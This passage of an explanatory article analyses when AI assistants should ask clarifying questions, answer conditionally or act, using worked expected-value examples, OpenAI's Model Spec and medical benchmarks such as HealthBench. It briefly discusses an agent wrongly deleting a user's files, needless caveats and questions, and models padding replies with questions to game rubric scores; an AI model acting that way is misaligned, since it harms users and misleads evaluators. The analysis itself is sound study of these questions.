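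In a second test, an agent did household tasks, such as making an omelette, for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied about half of the preferences. An agent that always asked did about as well but asked eleven times as many questions.

An assistant can also answer first and let the user correct it. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed this in the factual test, the agent that chose questions by value asked less and relied more on corrections, with no loss of correctness. Correction works when users can tell that the answer is wrong. But a pregnant woman who reads that ibuprofen is fine may have no reason to object, and may take the tablets before anyone corrects the mistake. Asking first is therefore most valuable when users don't know that the circumstance matters.

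### How people weigh uncertainty against cost

People seem to make a rough version of this calculation when they decide whether to ask. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people short scenarios, such as working in a bar when a customer asks, "What drinks do you have?" Participants could list all the drinks, only the soft drinks, or only the cocktails, or they could ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied the number of drinks of each kind (two or four) and whether customers were equally likely to want either kind or almost certain to want one of them.

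Uncertainty about the customer led people to ask more often, but only when the list was long. The effect on the log-odds of asking was 1.58 for long lists (95% credible interval 0.75 to 2.48) and −0.21 for short lists, where the interval included zero (−0.99 to 0.58). When the list was short and the customer's preference unclear, people tended to read out the whole list, which, much like a conditional answer, serves any customer.

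Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with "expected regret", which is how much someone can expect to lose by acting now rather than with full information. It equals the value of a question that would remove all uncertainty. In their model of the bar, guessing one kind of drink fails with probability $\epsilon$, while the full list always works but takes some effort $\delta$. The bartender picks the better option, so the expected regret is the smaller of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$.

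In the model's best fit to the data, $\delta$ was 0.32 for long lists and 0.11 for short ones, and $\epsilon$ was 0.49 for unpredictable customers and 0.17 for predictable ones. The expected regret is then 0.32 for a long list and an unpredictable customer, 0.17 for a long list and a predictable one, and 0.11 for a short list with either customer. This is consistent with people asking more under uncertainty only when the list was long. Versions of the model that ignored cost or uncertainty fitted the choices significantly worse. The full model still did not capture some of the pattern, because participants who guessed tended to choose whichever kind of drink the scenario had mentioned last.

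In the second experiment, 120 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask or to act when given instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. In the high-stakes scenarios, a mistake was serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Some uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points compared with none, but more uncertainty did not raise it further. Higher stakes raised it by only about 4.5 points.

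In the drug example, the risk of a mistake is multiplied by the harm it would do, so a mistake that is ten times as bad can make a question nearly ten times as valuable. The participants behaved more as if they followed a rule of thumb, asking when unsure and paying some attention to the stakes. However, they were only imagining the consequences, and the researchers never varied how much trouble it was to ask. A developer who trained a model to match these judgements might therefore get one that asks too often about trivial matters and too rarely about dangerous ones.

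### Where do the numbers come from?

Nobody knows the true utilities. If a wrong "yes" in the 5% example is worth −5 instead of −20, the value of the question falls from 0.95 to 0.30. Different kinds of harm are also hard to put on one scale. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that an overly long answer wastes time, while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible. A rubric writer makes the same judgement without the arithmetic when deciding which circumstances earn points and how many.

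The utilities also depend on what the user wants the answer for, which the user may not have mentioned. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table matters more, even though the food may seem more natural to ask about.

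The cost of a question varies between users, and over time for the same user. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They also warn that questions can call for sensitive information, such as medical symptoms, which adds to the cost in time and effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users limit how many words they will read and write per message. Only messages over the limit have a cost, which grows with the excess. LookOut also let users set their own utilities. Most people who use a chatbot have never stated such preferences, so a developer has to guess them or choose one cost for everybody.

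Users may not know the answer. The formula can treat an honest "I don't know" as one more possible reply, after which the assistant gives the best advice it can without the answer. A confident wrong reply does more damage. Suppose that one in five of the users for whom the drug is unsafe don't know about their condition, perhaps because no doctor has diagnosed it, and tell the assistant that they don't have it. In the 5% example, the assistant then wrongly says "yes" to 1% of all users. The average outcome after asking falls from 1 to 0.79, and the value of the question falls from 0.95 to 0.74. The question is still well worth asking, but an assistant that assumed every reply was correct would overestimate its value.

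Finally, a question may be useful only because it leads to another. Suppose 40% of users take some other medicine, and 1% of all users take one that makes the drug dangerous. The assistant asks, "Do you take any other medicines?" Among those who say yes, the risk is 2.5%, still below the 4.5% at which the advice changes, so the question has no value on its own. But if the assistant then asks which medicine they take, it can identify everyone at risk, and the two questions together are worth 0.21. An assistant that calculates the value of one question at a time would never ask the first.

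Asking "Which other medicines do you take, if any?" would solve the problem here, but the right follow-up often depends on an earlier reply. Looking several questions ahead would be a more general solution, but the number of possible conversations quickly becomes unmanageable. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore look only one question ahead, and they call the resulting estimate "myopic".

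## When is a conditional answer better than a question?

In the drug example so far, the assistant could either answer at once or ask first. It could also give a conditional answer: "Yes, unless you have the condition that makes this drug unsafe." Every user then gets the right advice straight away, without the assistant needing to learn who has the condition.

The drawback is that users must apply the condition themselves. Take the case in which the drug is unsafe for 5% of users, correct advice is worth 1 and a wrong "yes" is worth −20. Suppose that reading the longer answer costs every user 0.02, and that 10% of the users at risk take the drug anyway because they skim past the condition or don't realise it applies to them. (These numbers are invented too.) Those people make up 0.5% of all users, so the conditional answer is worth

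$$0.995\times 1+0.005\times(-20)-0.02=0.875$$

If every user replies truthfully, asking is worth 1 minus the burden of answering, $c$, so it is better than a conditional answer only if $c$ is below 0.125. When the only alternative was a blind "no", asking was worthwhile for any $c$ up to 0.95.

The value of the conditional answer depends heavily on how many at-risk users misapply it. If a share $m$ of them do, the answer is worth $0.98-1.05m$. The 1.05 is the 5% of users at risk multiplied by 21, the difference in value between correct advice and a wrong "yes".

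| Users at risk who misapply the answer | Value of the conditional answer | Asking is better if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| 2% | 0.959 | 0.041 |
| 10% | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 30% | 0.665 | 0.335 |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.545 |

If the penalty for asking a question is 0.05, asking becomes better than giving a conditional answer once about 3% of the users at risk misapply that answer. But even if half of them misapply it, a conditional answer is far better than a blind "no", which is worth 0.05.

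Conditions also take time to read, so a rare and fairly mild danger may not be worth mentioning. If the drug is unsafe for only 0.1% of users and 10% of those users misapply the answer, the conditional answer is worth about 0.978, slightly less than the 0.979 for a plain "yes". If the drug could kill the users it is unsafe for, so that a wrong "yes" is worth −1,000, the conditional answer is worth 0.88 and the plain "yes" about zero.

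### Who has to judge whether the condition applies?

A conditional answer might warn people with "a heart condition", but someone whose blood pressure is normal as long as they take their tablets may not think they have one. If the assistant instead asks, "Do you have any long-term illnesses, and what do you take for them?", the user only has to report facts, and the assistant decides what they mean for the advice. A narrower question, "Do you have a heart condition?", leaves that judgement with the user, as the conditional answer does. Its main advantage over the conditional answer is that it is harder to skim past.

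Neither approach helps people who don't know the relevant fact. If one in five of the users at risk has an undiagnosed condition, the value of asking falls to 0.79, as before. The value of the conditional answer also falls, to about 0.686 if 10% of the remaining users at risk misapply it. The gap shrinks from 0.125 to 0.104, because asking is better only for users whose mistakes the assistant would have caught.

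Conditional answers work well when the conditions form a simple list, such as several illnesses that all rule out the same drug. They become unwieldy when circumstances interact. If the right dose depends on whether the user is over 60, has kidney disease and takes a second medicine, a conditional answer has to cover eight cases. Asking three questions first would let the model give only the advice that applies. The target replies in *MTRAG-UN* likewise change from answers to questions as the number of possible readings grows.

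With a conditional answer, the user doesn't have to disclose anything. A woman who would rather not tell a chatbot that she is pregnant can still read what to do if she is. The answer also helps people who never write back. In the example, suppose that leaving without advice is worth 0. A question on its own then does worse than the conditional answer if more than one user in eight leaves, even if replying takes no effort.

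The assistant can avoid much of this loss by giving the conditional answer and then asking its question. Users then have the advice even if they leave, and can get a more precise version by replying. If the follow-up corrects every mistake among those who reply, the question is worth adding as long as the burden of replying is less than 0.105 for each of them. That is probably too optimistic, because the question is meant for users who wrongly believe the condition doesn't apply to them, and they have little reason to reply when they think they already have their answer. Asking which illnesses they have and explaining why it matters might help, but a question at the end of a complete answer is easy to ignore.

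### When the user may need an ambulance

In an emergency, waiting for a reply can do harm. Suppose 5% of the people who ask about a symptom need urgent care, and the delay from asking them a question and waiting for the answer does each of them 3 units of harm on the same scale. The average harm per user is then 0.15, which exceeds the 0.125 limit in the example, so a conditional answer would be better even if the question were no trouble to answer.

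If someone describes an obvious emergency, the assistant should tell them to get help before it asks anything. If it can't tell whether there is an emergency, it should put the conditional advice first, so the user can act on it without answering a question. To a user who mentions only chest pain, it might write, "If the pain is spreading to your arm or jaw, or you are sweating or short of breath, call an ambulance now. If not, when did it start, and what were you doing?"

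HealthBench takes a similar approach to conversations about emergency referrals. Physicians labelled some of these "conditionally emergent", meaning that the need for immediate care depends on something the user hasn't said. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage*, You, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that HealthBench accepts either a description of the likely scenarios in which the user should seek emergency care or a question about the crucial missing fact.

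The researchers tested five models on 453 of these conversations. The models gave a probability for each of three labels (emergency, conditional and non-emergency) rather than writing replies to the user. One model, Jev, is built to return probabilities over whatever options a developer lists. The other four were DeepSeek Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, with their reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum.

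The researchers first described the conditional label more narrowly than HealthBench does, telling the model to seek the missing information before deciding. They later ran Jev again with both that description and one that also accepted likely scenarios. The broader description changed only 10 of the 453 decisions, and the share of conditional conversations that Jev recognised rose from 85.0% to 86.7%.

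Requiring a question may still make a difference. Jev only sorts conversations, and it apparently sorted them by whether something was missing, regardless of which remedy the label described. A model that writes replies might behave quite differently if a rubric accepted only a question. The narrower description also allowed conditional emergency advice "when appropriate", so the two descriptions were already similar.

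GPT-5.6 Luna labelled 63 of the 180 conditional conversations as emergencies, while Jev did so for 21. But Jev also labelled 61 of the 134 non-emergencies as conditional. An assistant that acted on Jev's labels would give nearly half of the users with no emergency a warning or a question they didn't need.

### When a question is the only option

The same study used CARE-Bench, a triage benchmark that reveals a patient's case in stages. At each stage, the model must choose between asking for the smallest necessary clarification and recommending self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. It can't choose conditional advice. Clarification was the right choice at 37 of the 135 decision points in the main test, but the models rarely chose it.

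| Model | Times it chose clarification, out of 37 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4 |
| Jev | 3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 |

Jev did very well at recognising HealthBench's conditional cases but very badly on CARE-Bench. You et al. note that HealthBench permits conditional advice after a full conversation, whereas CARE-Bench requires clarification at that stage. This may explain part of the gap, but the cases and the other labels also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of allowing a conditional answer.

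Jev had seemed unable to detect missing information when "ask" was an option alongside three kinds of care. When the researchers asked it separately whether it had enough information to recommend care, it flagged 36 of the 37 points that needed clarification, but also 54 of the 98 that didn't. In a follow-up, rewording the first sentence of the question changed 15 or 17 of the 135 decisions, depending on Jev's answer format.

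Jev gave a probability each time, so a developer could set the threshold for asking above 50%. The researchers chose a stricter cut-off using separate cases, aiming to flag at most 10% of the points that needed no clarification. On the test cases, Jev caught 26 of the 37 real gaps and wrongly flagged 15 of the 98 other points, about 15%. The developer still has to decide how to weigh missed gaps against needless questions, and the balance should be very different for a possible heart attack than for a possible cold.

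CARE-Bench's four labels also don't cover the chest-pain reply above. The reply recommends urgent care under some conditions and asks for clarification otherwise, so a grader would have to ignore half of it to label it. If a developer used such labels as a training reward, the reward would not encourage the model to combine a recommendation with a question.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

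In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to decide whether to ask by weighing the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The model should first look for the missing information in the conversation, the user's files or the web, and ask only if it is still unsure. By default, it should "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what further information would help. It should not do this if the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, or if the task is too ambiguous or difficult to attempt with the information available.

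The examples give a better idea of where OpenAI draws the line.

| Request | Reply OpenAI wants | Reply OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | List colleges in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant another Rochester | Ask which Rochester |
| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which of three teams, or use a remembered fact about which team the user supports | Pick a team without any context |
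| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about tone and shared memories | Write a generic card |
| The purpose of a pill in a blurry photo | Ask for the name of the medication | Guess ibuprofen, or refuse to help |

In the Rochester reply, the assistant states its assumption, so anyone who wanted Minnesota will notice at once. A generic card is harmless, but in OpenAI's view it wouldn't move the conversation forward. A conditional answer wouldn't help with the card either, since the assistant can't write one for every marriage. The photo of the pill is closest to the drug example, because a user who trusts a wrong guess could be hurt.

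OpenAI treats automated uses differently. When a developer asks the model to translate Python code into JavaScript and return only valid code, the model shouldn't ask where the code will run, because another program may use the output and a question in plain English could break it. OpenAI prefers that the model state its assumption in a comment inside the code.

OpenAI's list of possible responses includes asking, stating assumptions, making informed guesses and suggesting what would improve the answer, but not conditional answers. Two other passages come close to describing them. When the user's intent is unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess", and according to the heading of the Giants example, a "comprehensive answer" is acceptable in place of a question. A robust answer is presumably one that holds up whatever the user meant.

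The Model Spec also tells models to assume that users have the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person, partly to avoid trivial questions. This is sensible for a list of colleges, but it would be dangerous if a model also assumed that users have average bodies. A pregnant woman with back pain wants relief like anyone else, but the answer that suits the average person could harm her baby. The exception for assumptions that would be harmful if wrong covers her case, but only if the model considers that she might be pregnant.

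The section on clarifying questions is a guideline, the document's lowest level of authority for instructions, so a user or developer can override it even implicitly. The passages about robust answers and average users come from sections with the highest level. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "a target for where we want model behavior to go" and doesn't claim that its models already follow it perfectly. The wording on questions may have changed since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The summary of the August update mentions new guidance on false premises and "a few other small changes", but nothing specific about clarifying questions.

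User feedback can push models away from conditional answers, because these answers consist of caveats. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would give fewer unnecessary caveats, and said the change reflected user feedback. A model trained this way has to drop "consult a doctor before taking any medicine" but keep "don't take this if you are pregnant", and a user who isn't pregnant may find both equally annoying.

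### When the assistant has to act

An agent that deletes files or books flights often can't use a conditional answer. It can write "if you still need these emails, keep them", but it still has to either delete the emails or leave them. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that misunderstands and deletes all the files.

An agent can often choose an action that does little harm if its guess is wrong. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the approved reply, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, then asks whether that sounds good.

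Archiving also makes the question less valuable. Suppose 5% of users will need one of the emails again. Correct handling is worth 1, wrongly deleting the email is worth −20, and wrongly archiving it is worth 0.8 because the user only has to move it back. Archiving everything without asking is then worth 0.99 on average, so a question could add at most 0.01. The agent might reasonably archive the emails and tell the user where they are. OpenAI's assistant asks anyway, perhaps because unsubscribing is harder to reverse and because the user said "delete".

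OpenAI wants an agent to settle the important uncertainties before it starts and to agree with the user on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what it may do, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask. In the approved reply for a business trip to London, the assistant sets out the whole plan in one message, including a $4,000 budget and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections before booking anything. The user can approve eight or ten details with one "yes". By contrast, GPT-5.2 often asked its first question late in the simulated office tasks, when a wrong guess may already have had consequences.

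Once the work has started, the assistant should announce the steps that the request logically requires, but it needn't wait for approval to take them. It should ask before doing anything the request doesn't clearly imply. It should also check before an action with serious consequences if the instruction looks like a mistake, for example if the user seems to have left out a "not". If the action is sensitive or irreversible, the assistant should say what information it will send and to whom, rather than just asking "Shall I go ahead?", so that a user who is about to text the wrong person can notice the mistake.

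OpenAI gives its rules on scope and side effects the highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers can switch them off. But it also warns against asking too often. If an agent requests approval for every trivial step, people may start approving everything automatically, and then they will probably approve a step they should have stopped.

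## How do HealthBench and other rubrics credit asking and hedging?

Scoring how well a model follows advice on when to ask, such as the Model Spec's, requires deciding in advance how many points a question or a conditional answer is worth for each request. OpenAI did this for health conversations in HealthBench, which it released in 2025. Other researchers have since adapted HealthBench in several ways.

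### How HealthBench produces a score

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations between a language model and a user, either a member of the public or a health professional. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the next reply. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JADE*, report that 262 physicians spent 11 months writing 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation.

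Every criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, as Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain. A positive criterion describes something a good reply does, and a negative one describes a fault. The grader is a language model, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's original version. The score is

$$s=\frac{\sum_k p_k m_k}{\sum_{k:\,p_k>0}p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. The denominator adds up only the positive points, so a perfect reply scores 1 and a harmful one can score below zero.

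Ravichandran and colleagues give an example from DR. INFO, a medical assistant made by their company, Synduct. A clinician wrote that a patient with haemophilia was still bleeding into a joint after treatment and that the patient's blood pressure was dropping. DR. INFO earned 7 points for recommending fluids. It didn't tell the clinician to call for emergency help, so it missed 10 points and lost another 10 under a negative criterion. It also missed 8 points by giving no specific dose of clotting factor. Its score was −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12.

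The scoring code that Ravichandran and colleagues print would raise this score to zero before averaging. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes averaging the scores first, then raising the average to zero if it is negative. If a second reply scored 0.8, the average would be 0.40 by the first method and 0.34 by the second. The difference could be considerable on a set of difficult conversations, where many replies score below zero.

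Researchers often use only part of the benchmark, or a later version for clinicians.

| Set | Conversations | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | The full benchmark |
| HealthBench Consensus | 3,671 | Conversations with at least one positive criterion that physicians agreed on |
| HealthBench Hard | 1,000 | Conversations on which leading models did especially badly |
| HealthBench Professional | 525 | Separate conversations written by clinicians, selected from 15,079 |

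### Context-seeking, hedging and context awareness

OpenAI sorted the conversations into seven themes and the criteria into five "axes", such as accuracy and completeness. Three of these themes and axes concern circumstances the user has not given, and they are easy to confuse.

| Label | What it applies to | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Context-seeking | 594 conversations | Whether the model notices that important details are missing and asks for them |
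| Hedging, or responding under uncertainty | Conversations | Whether the model expresses suitable doubt when the situation is ambiguous or the evidence is weak |
| Context awareness | Criteria in any conversation | Whether the reply suits the user, their location and what they have already said, and asks for more when necessary |

Conversations in the context-seeking theme can also be graded on accuracy or clear writing, so a model can earn points there without asking anything. Conversations in the hedging theme can also call for a question. Lin and colleagues describe that theme as a test of whether a model can tell reducible from irreducible uncertainty. A missing circumstance is reducible because the user can supply it.

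A high score for context awareness doesn't mean that a model asks many questions, because a criterion for context awareness can also give credit for not asking. In another of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a clinician writes that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is "going downhill fast", with oxygen still dropping. One criterion gives 5 points to a reply that is relevant and doesn't seek unnecessary context.

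The labels have been confused in published results. Ravichandran and colleagues report that DR. INFO scored 0.62 for "Context Seeking", but the score appears in a table of the five axes that has no entry for context awareness. It is probably the context awareness score, and it is weak evidence of how DR. INFO did on the context-seeking conversations.

Their example from the hedging theme shows how generously a grader can apply a criterion. The user demands a final cause for a headache and refuses to give any more information. DR. INFO replies that it can't diagnose the headache from so little, names causes from dehydration to infection, and recommends seeing a professional. The reply receives full marks on two criteria worth 5 points each.

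One criterion required "appropriate hedging or conditional responses". Ravichandran and colleagues gave credit for it because the reply said that no diagnosis was possible, which is a hedge in a loose sense. This user had ruled out answering questions, so a conditional answer would have been more useful, such as one saying which kinds of headache need emergency care. The other criterion required the reply to answer the query and recommend professional advice. They mention only the advice in their explanation, although the reply had declined to answer. When one criterion contains two requirements, a grader can easily overlook one. Lin and colleagues' instructions for generating criteria therefore allow only one check per criterion.

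### One reply, scored

Suppose a parent asks, "How often should I get my newborn vaccinated to follow the recommended schedule?" The schedule depends on the country, which the parent hasn't mentioned. Here is an invented rubric for this question in the style of HealthBench.

| Criterion | Axis | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which country the family lives in | Context awareness | +7 |
| Asks whether the baby has had any vaccines yet | Context awareness | +4 |
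| Gives correct ages for the first vaccines in at least one country | Accuracy | +6 |
| Presents one country's schedule as if it applied everywhere | Accuracy | −6 |

A model replies: "Schedules differ between countries. In the UK, babies have their first routine vaccines at 8, 12 and 16 weeks. Which country do you live in?" The reply earns 7 points for the question and 6 for the ages, so its score is 13/17, or 0.76. Without the question, it would score 6/17, or 0.35. A reply that gave the British ages without naming the country would earn 6 points and lose 6, for a score of 0.

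A conditional answer that listed the schedules for ten countries would also score only 0.35, although it might serve most parents. The rubric writer could fix this by adding "or explains how the schedule differs between countries" to the criterion for asking. As You and colleagues noted, HealthBench accepts either a question or a conditional answer in conversations about possible emergencies.

### What one reply can't show

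In HealthBench, nobody answers the model's question. The grader gives credit for asking about the country, and the test ends there. Two models might both ask, but if the parent answered "Kenya", one would give the Kenyan schedule and the other would repeat the British one. They would still receive the same score, because neither writes a second reply.

The score does show that a model mentioned the gap and asked for something the physicians considered important. But models often make poor use of the replies they get, as in the MediQ experiments, so a model could learn to ask and raise its HealthBench score without giving better final advice.

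The single reply also can't show whether the parent could or would have answered the question, so the points reflect only how valuable the physicians expected the question to be.

Conversations with several turns test the related skill of using facts the user has already given. The earlier assistant messages are fixed, so the model being tested didn't choose the questions in them. In HealthBench Professional, 115 of the 525 conversations contain follow-up messages from the user. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that their test software had been passing only the last message to MDIA, the medical system they were building. If a user asked what a certain diet is and then said "now give me a table", MDIA would receive only the request for a table.

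Giving the model the whole conversation instead of only the last message raised the average score from 61.0 to 66.0 out of 100 with one grader and from 52.2 to 58.5 with another. Nearly all of the gain came from 22% of the conversations, so scores on those must have risen by more than 20 points on average. Mistakenly leaving out the earlier messages particularly distorts any measurement of asking, because a model that sees only the last message may sensibly ask for a fact the user gave earlier, and a grader with the full conversation will consider the question needless.

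### How much does a question cost in length?

Long replies tend to meet more criteria simply because they contain more. With HealthBench Professional, OpenAI introduced an adjustment for this:

$$s_{\text{adj}}=s-c\,(L-2000)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the reply in characters, excluding any hidden reasoning. The constant $c$ is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard. A reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains them.

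| Change to the reply | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a 30-character question | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| Adding 300 characters of questions | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| Adding 1,500 characters of conditions | −4.4 | −11.8 |

(These are points out of 100.)

Asking "Which country do you live in?" adds about 30 characters and earns 41 points out of 100 in the invented rubric, so the length adjustment hardly matters. A conditional answer that listed all ten schedules, at 150 characters each, would lose almost 12 points to it on HealthBench Hard. When there are many possible circumstances, the adjustment therefore favours asking over explaining.

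The length penalty does little to discourage needless questions. Suppose a model adds ten questions of 40 characters each, hoping that one matches the rubric. This lowers its score by 3.1 points on HealthBench Hard and 1.2 on HealthBench Professional. If a match earns 41 points, adding the questions raises the expected score whenever the chance of a match is above about 8% on Hard or 3% on Professional. Only a negative criterion for unnecessary questions would prevent this.

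The adjustment penalizes the amount of text the user has to read, but the main burden of a question is answering it. "What medicines do you take?" is shorter than a sentence of sympathy, yet an elderly patient might have to fetch a dozen medicine boxes to answer it.

### What have models scored?

Ravichandran and colleagues list HealthBench Hard scores of 46 out of 100 for GPT-5, 42 for GPT-5.2, 40 for GPT-5.1, 23 for Grok 3 and 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their own system, DR. INFO, which searches medical sources before it answers, scored 68 in February 2026. Part of its lead could come from a difference in scoring, if they raised each negative score to zero before averaging and the other models' averages included the negative scores.

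For HealthBench Professional, Cruz and Rey-Blanco give the following scores as of May 2026, with GPT-5.4 as the grader.

| Source of the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| MDIA | 62.7 |

MDIA is a product of their company, TietAI, and they call its lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians "directional rather than decisive" because it is within the margin of error. The scoring formula they describe has no length adjustment. MDIA's target reply length is 2,000 to 3,000 characters, so the adjustment could lower a typical reply's score by up to about 3 points. If OpenAI's published 59.0 already includes the adjustment, applying it to MDIA may remove most of the lead.

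The choice of grader matters about as much. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, MDIA's score rose from 62.7 to 65.9. The two graders' scores for an earlier version differed by 7.5 points (66.0 and 58.5). MDIA itself runs on Gemini models, so the Gemini grader may have given higher scores to a familiar style, though the experiment can't establish that.

None of these totals measure how well a model asks. OpenAI groups HealthBench Professional by the clinician's task (consultation, writing or research) rather than by theme. In 2025, the Chinese company Baichuan reported that its medical model Baichuan-M2 scored 55.8 out of 100 on the context-seeking conversations in the full HealthBench. That result is now old, and it combines points for asking with points for everything else in those conversations.

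### A test that looks only at the questions

To build ClinicalInquiryBench, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Knowledge to Care*, selected 1,498 HealthBench conversations that called for more context and turned their criteria into lists of questions weighted by importance. That is more than twice the number of conversations in the context-seeking theme, presumably because conversations in other themes also have physician-written criteria about asking questions. Each case has about five target questions. For the newborn's vaccinations, they include the country and whether the baby has had any vaccines yet.

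The model writes all its questions at once, and another language model checks which targets they match. The score is the weighted recall:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{total weight of the target questions that the model asked}}{\text{total weight of all target questions}}$$

Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet got these results on the test set.

| Model and method | Questions per case | Recall |
|---|---|---|
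| Haiku, free to choose how many to ask | 7 | 0.52 |
| Haiku, told to ask 20 | 20 | 0.63 |
| Sonnet, free to choose how many to ask | 10 | 0.59 |
| Sonnet, told to ask 20 | 20 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet with extra medical knowledge and examples | 20 | 0.77 |

In the last row, Sonnet used the team's method, which looks up related symptoms and possible diagnoses in a database of medical concepts. The method also shows Sonnet examples of difficult cases with the right questions. This added 13 points of recall with the same number of questions, so the questions themselves had plenty of room to improve.

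The score doesn't penalize questions that match no target. Sun and colleagues left out precision, the share of a model's questions that match a target, because it would "unfairly penalize clinically valid but unmatched questions". Their concern is reasonable, since a physician's list is never complete. But in their results, the extra questions uncovered few new targets. If the weights are roughly equal, Haiku's 13 additional questions per case uncovered about half a target, or one for every 24 questions. Sonnet needed about 40 additional questions for each new target.

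A long list of questions may be acceptable for gathering information before a patient sees a doctor, which is the intended use, but it would be a poor reply to someone who typed one line into a chatbot. ClinicalInquiryBench also contains no clear requests, so it tests what a model asks but not whether it asks only when a request is unclear.

The vaccination case includes a more basic mistake. Without help, the model produced "What side effects should I expect and how to manage them?", which is a question a parent would ask a doctor. It doesn't ask for any of the facts the assistant is missing, but a grader that only checked for a question mark would have given it credit.

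### Separating essential questions from useful ones

When a grader adds up points, minor successes can make up for a serious omission. For example, a reply to the parent might ask whether the baby has had any vaccines yet and give the correct vaccination ages for the UK, but never ask which country the family is in. It would earn 10 of the 17 points in the invented rubric, a score of 0.59.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, September 2026) describes a way to prevent this. The rubric scores information seeking on a separate scale from 1 to 5. Before anyone looks at a model's replies, each case's writers list which requests for information are essential and which are merely useful. A request is essential if leaving it out would seriously compromise the assessment or decision. A model that misses an essential request can score at most 2,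 however many useful questions it asks.

If the country counted as essential, the reply to the parent would score at most 2 out of 5, unless it met the need in another way that clinicians accept. A conditional answer covering the parent's country might qualify for the exception if the case writers had allowed for it.

A model scores 3 if it asks for everything essential but targets its questions poorly. To score 5, it must choose questions that help distinguish between the possibilities, explain how the answers would matter, and avoid collecting unnecessary information. The scale therefore discourages both asking too little and asking too much, although asking too many questions lowers the score less than omitting an essential one.

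Case writers must decide which questions are essential using only what was known when the model could have asked. If a patient with an ordinary cough turns out to have a rare disease, a question that would have revealed it isn't essential for that reason alone. The rubric also gives credit for a good question when the patient can't answer it, and records separately whether the model got the information.

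Jiang and colleagues have a separate scale for how a model uses the facts it has. A model that asks for the right facts and then misunderstands them would score well on seeking information and badly on describing the patient's problem. HealthBench can't distinguish a failure to ask from a failure to understand the answers within a single reply, because the user hasn't answered yet. Distinguishing them requires an interactive test in which a patient or user simulator can reply.

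Their uncertainty scale is also stricter about vague hedges than the scoring of DR. INFO's headache reply. A reply that says "Please consult a doctor" without engaging with the specific uncertainty earns 2 out of 5. A reply that says which missing fact causes the uncertainty earns 3. The highest score goes to a reply that separates what is established from what is merely possible and, where relevant, suggests a sensible way to find out more.

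Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether clinicians who use this rubric agree with one another. They chose the maximum of 2 by judgement. Even trained examiners reached only fair to good agreement on reasoning when they used one of the tools the rubric draws on, which was designed for human trainees. Much of the difficulty also falls to the case writers, who must divide questions into essential and useful. Two doctors who agree that a question is worth asking may disagree about whether a safe decision is possible without it.

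### Do different checklists agree about asking?

Lin and colleagues provide some of the only published reliability figures for the context-seeking theme. Their system, JADE, uses a language model to write a new checklist for each task, guided by general principles called skills. They wanted to know whether these checklists could replace the ones physicians wrote.

They took 474 single-message tasks from HealthBench Hard and scored replies with both kinds of checklist. Then they calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rank the replies in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The last column shows the correlation after they removed about 10% of the tasks.

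| Theme | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | With skills, after removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-seeking | 81 | 0.253 | 0.153 | 0.331 |
| Hedging | 71 | 0.245 | 0.197 | 0.407 |
| Emergency referrals | 34 | 0.194 | 0.287 | 0.438 |
| All seven themes | 474 | 0.154 | 0.228 | 0.379 |

These low correlations show that the ranking of replies depends a great deal on who wrote the checklist. The new checklists ranked replies to context-seeking tasks very differently from the physicians' checklists, even though Lin and colleagues had a language model derive the skills from the physicians' checklists for these themes. The comparison doesn't measure whether a grader agrees with physicians about a given reply, since no physician graded the replies.

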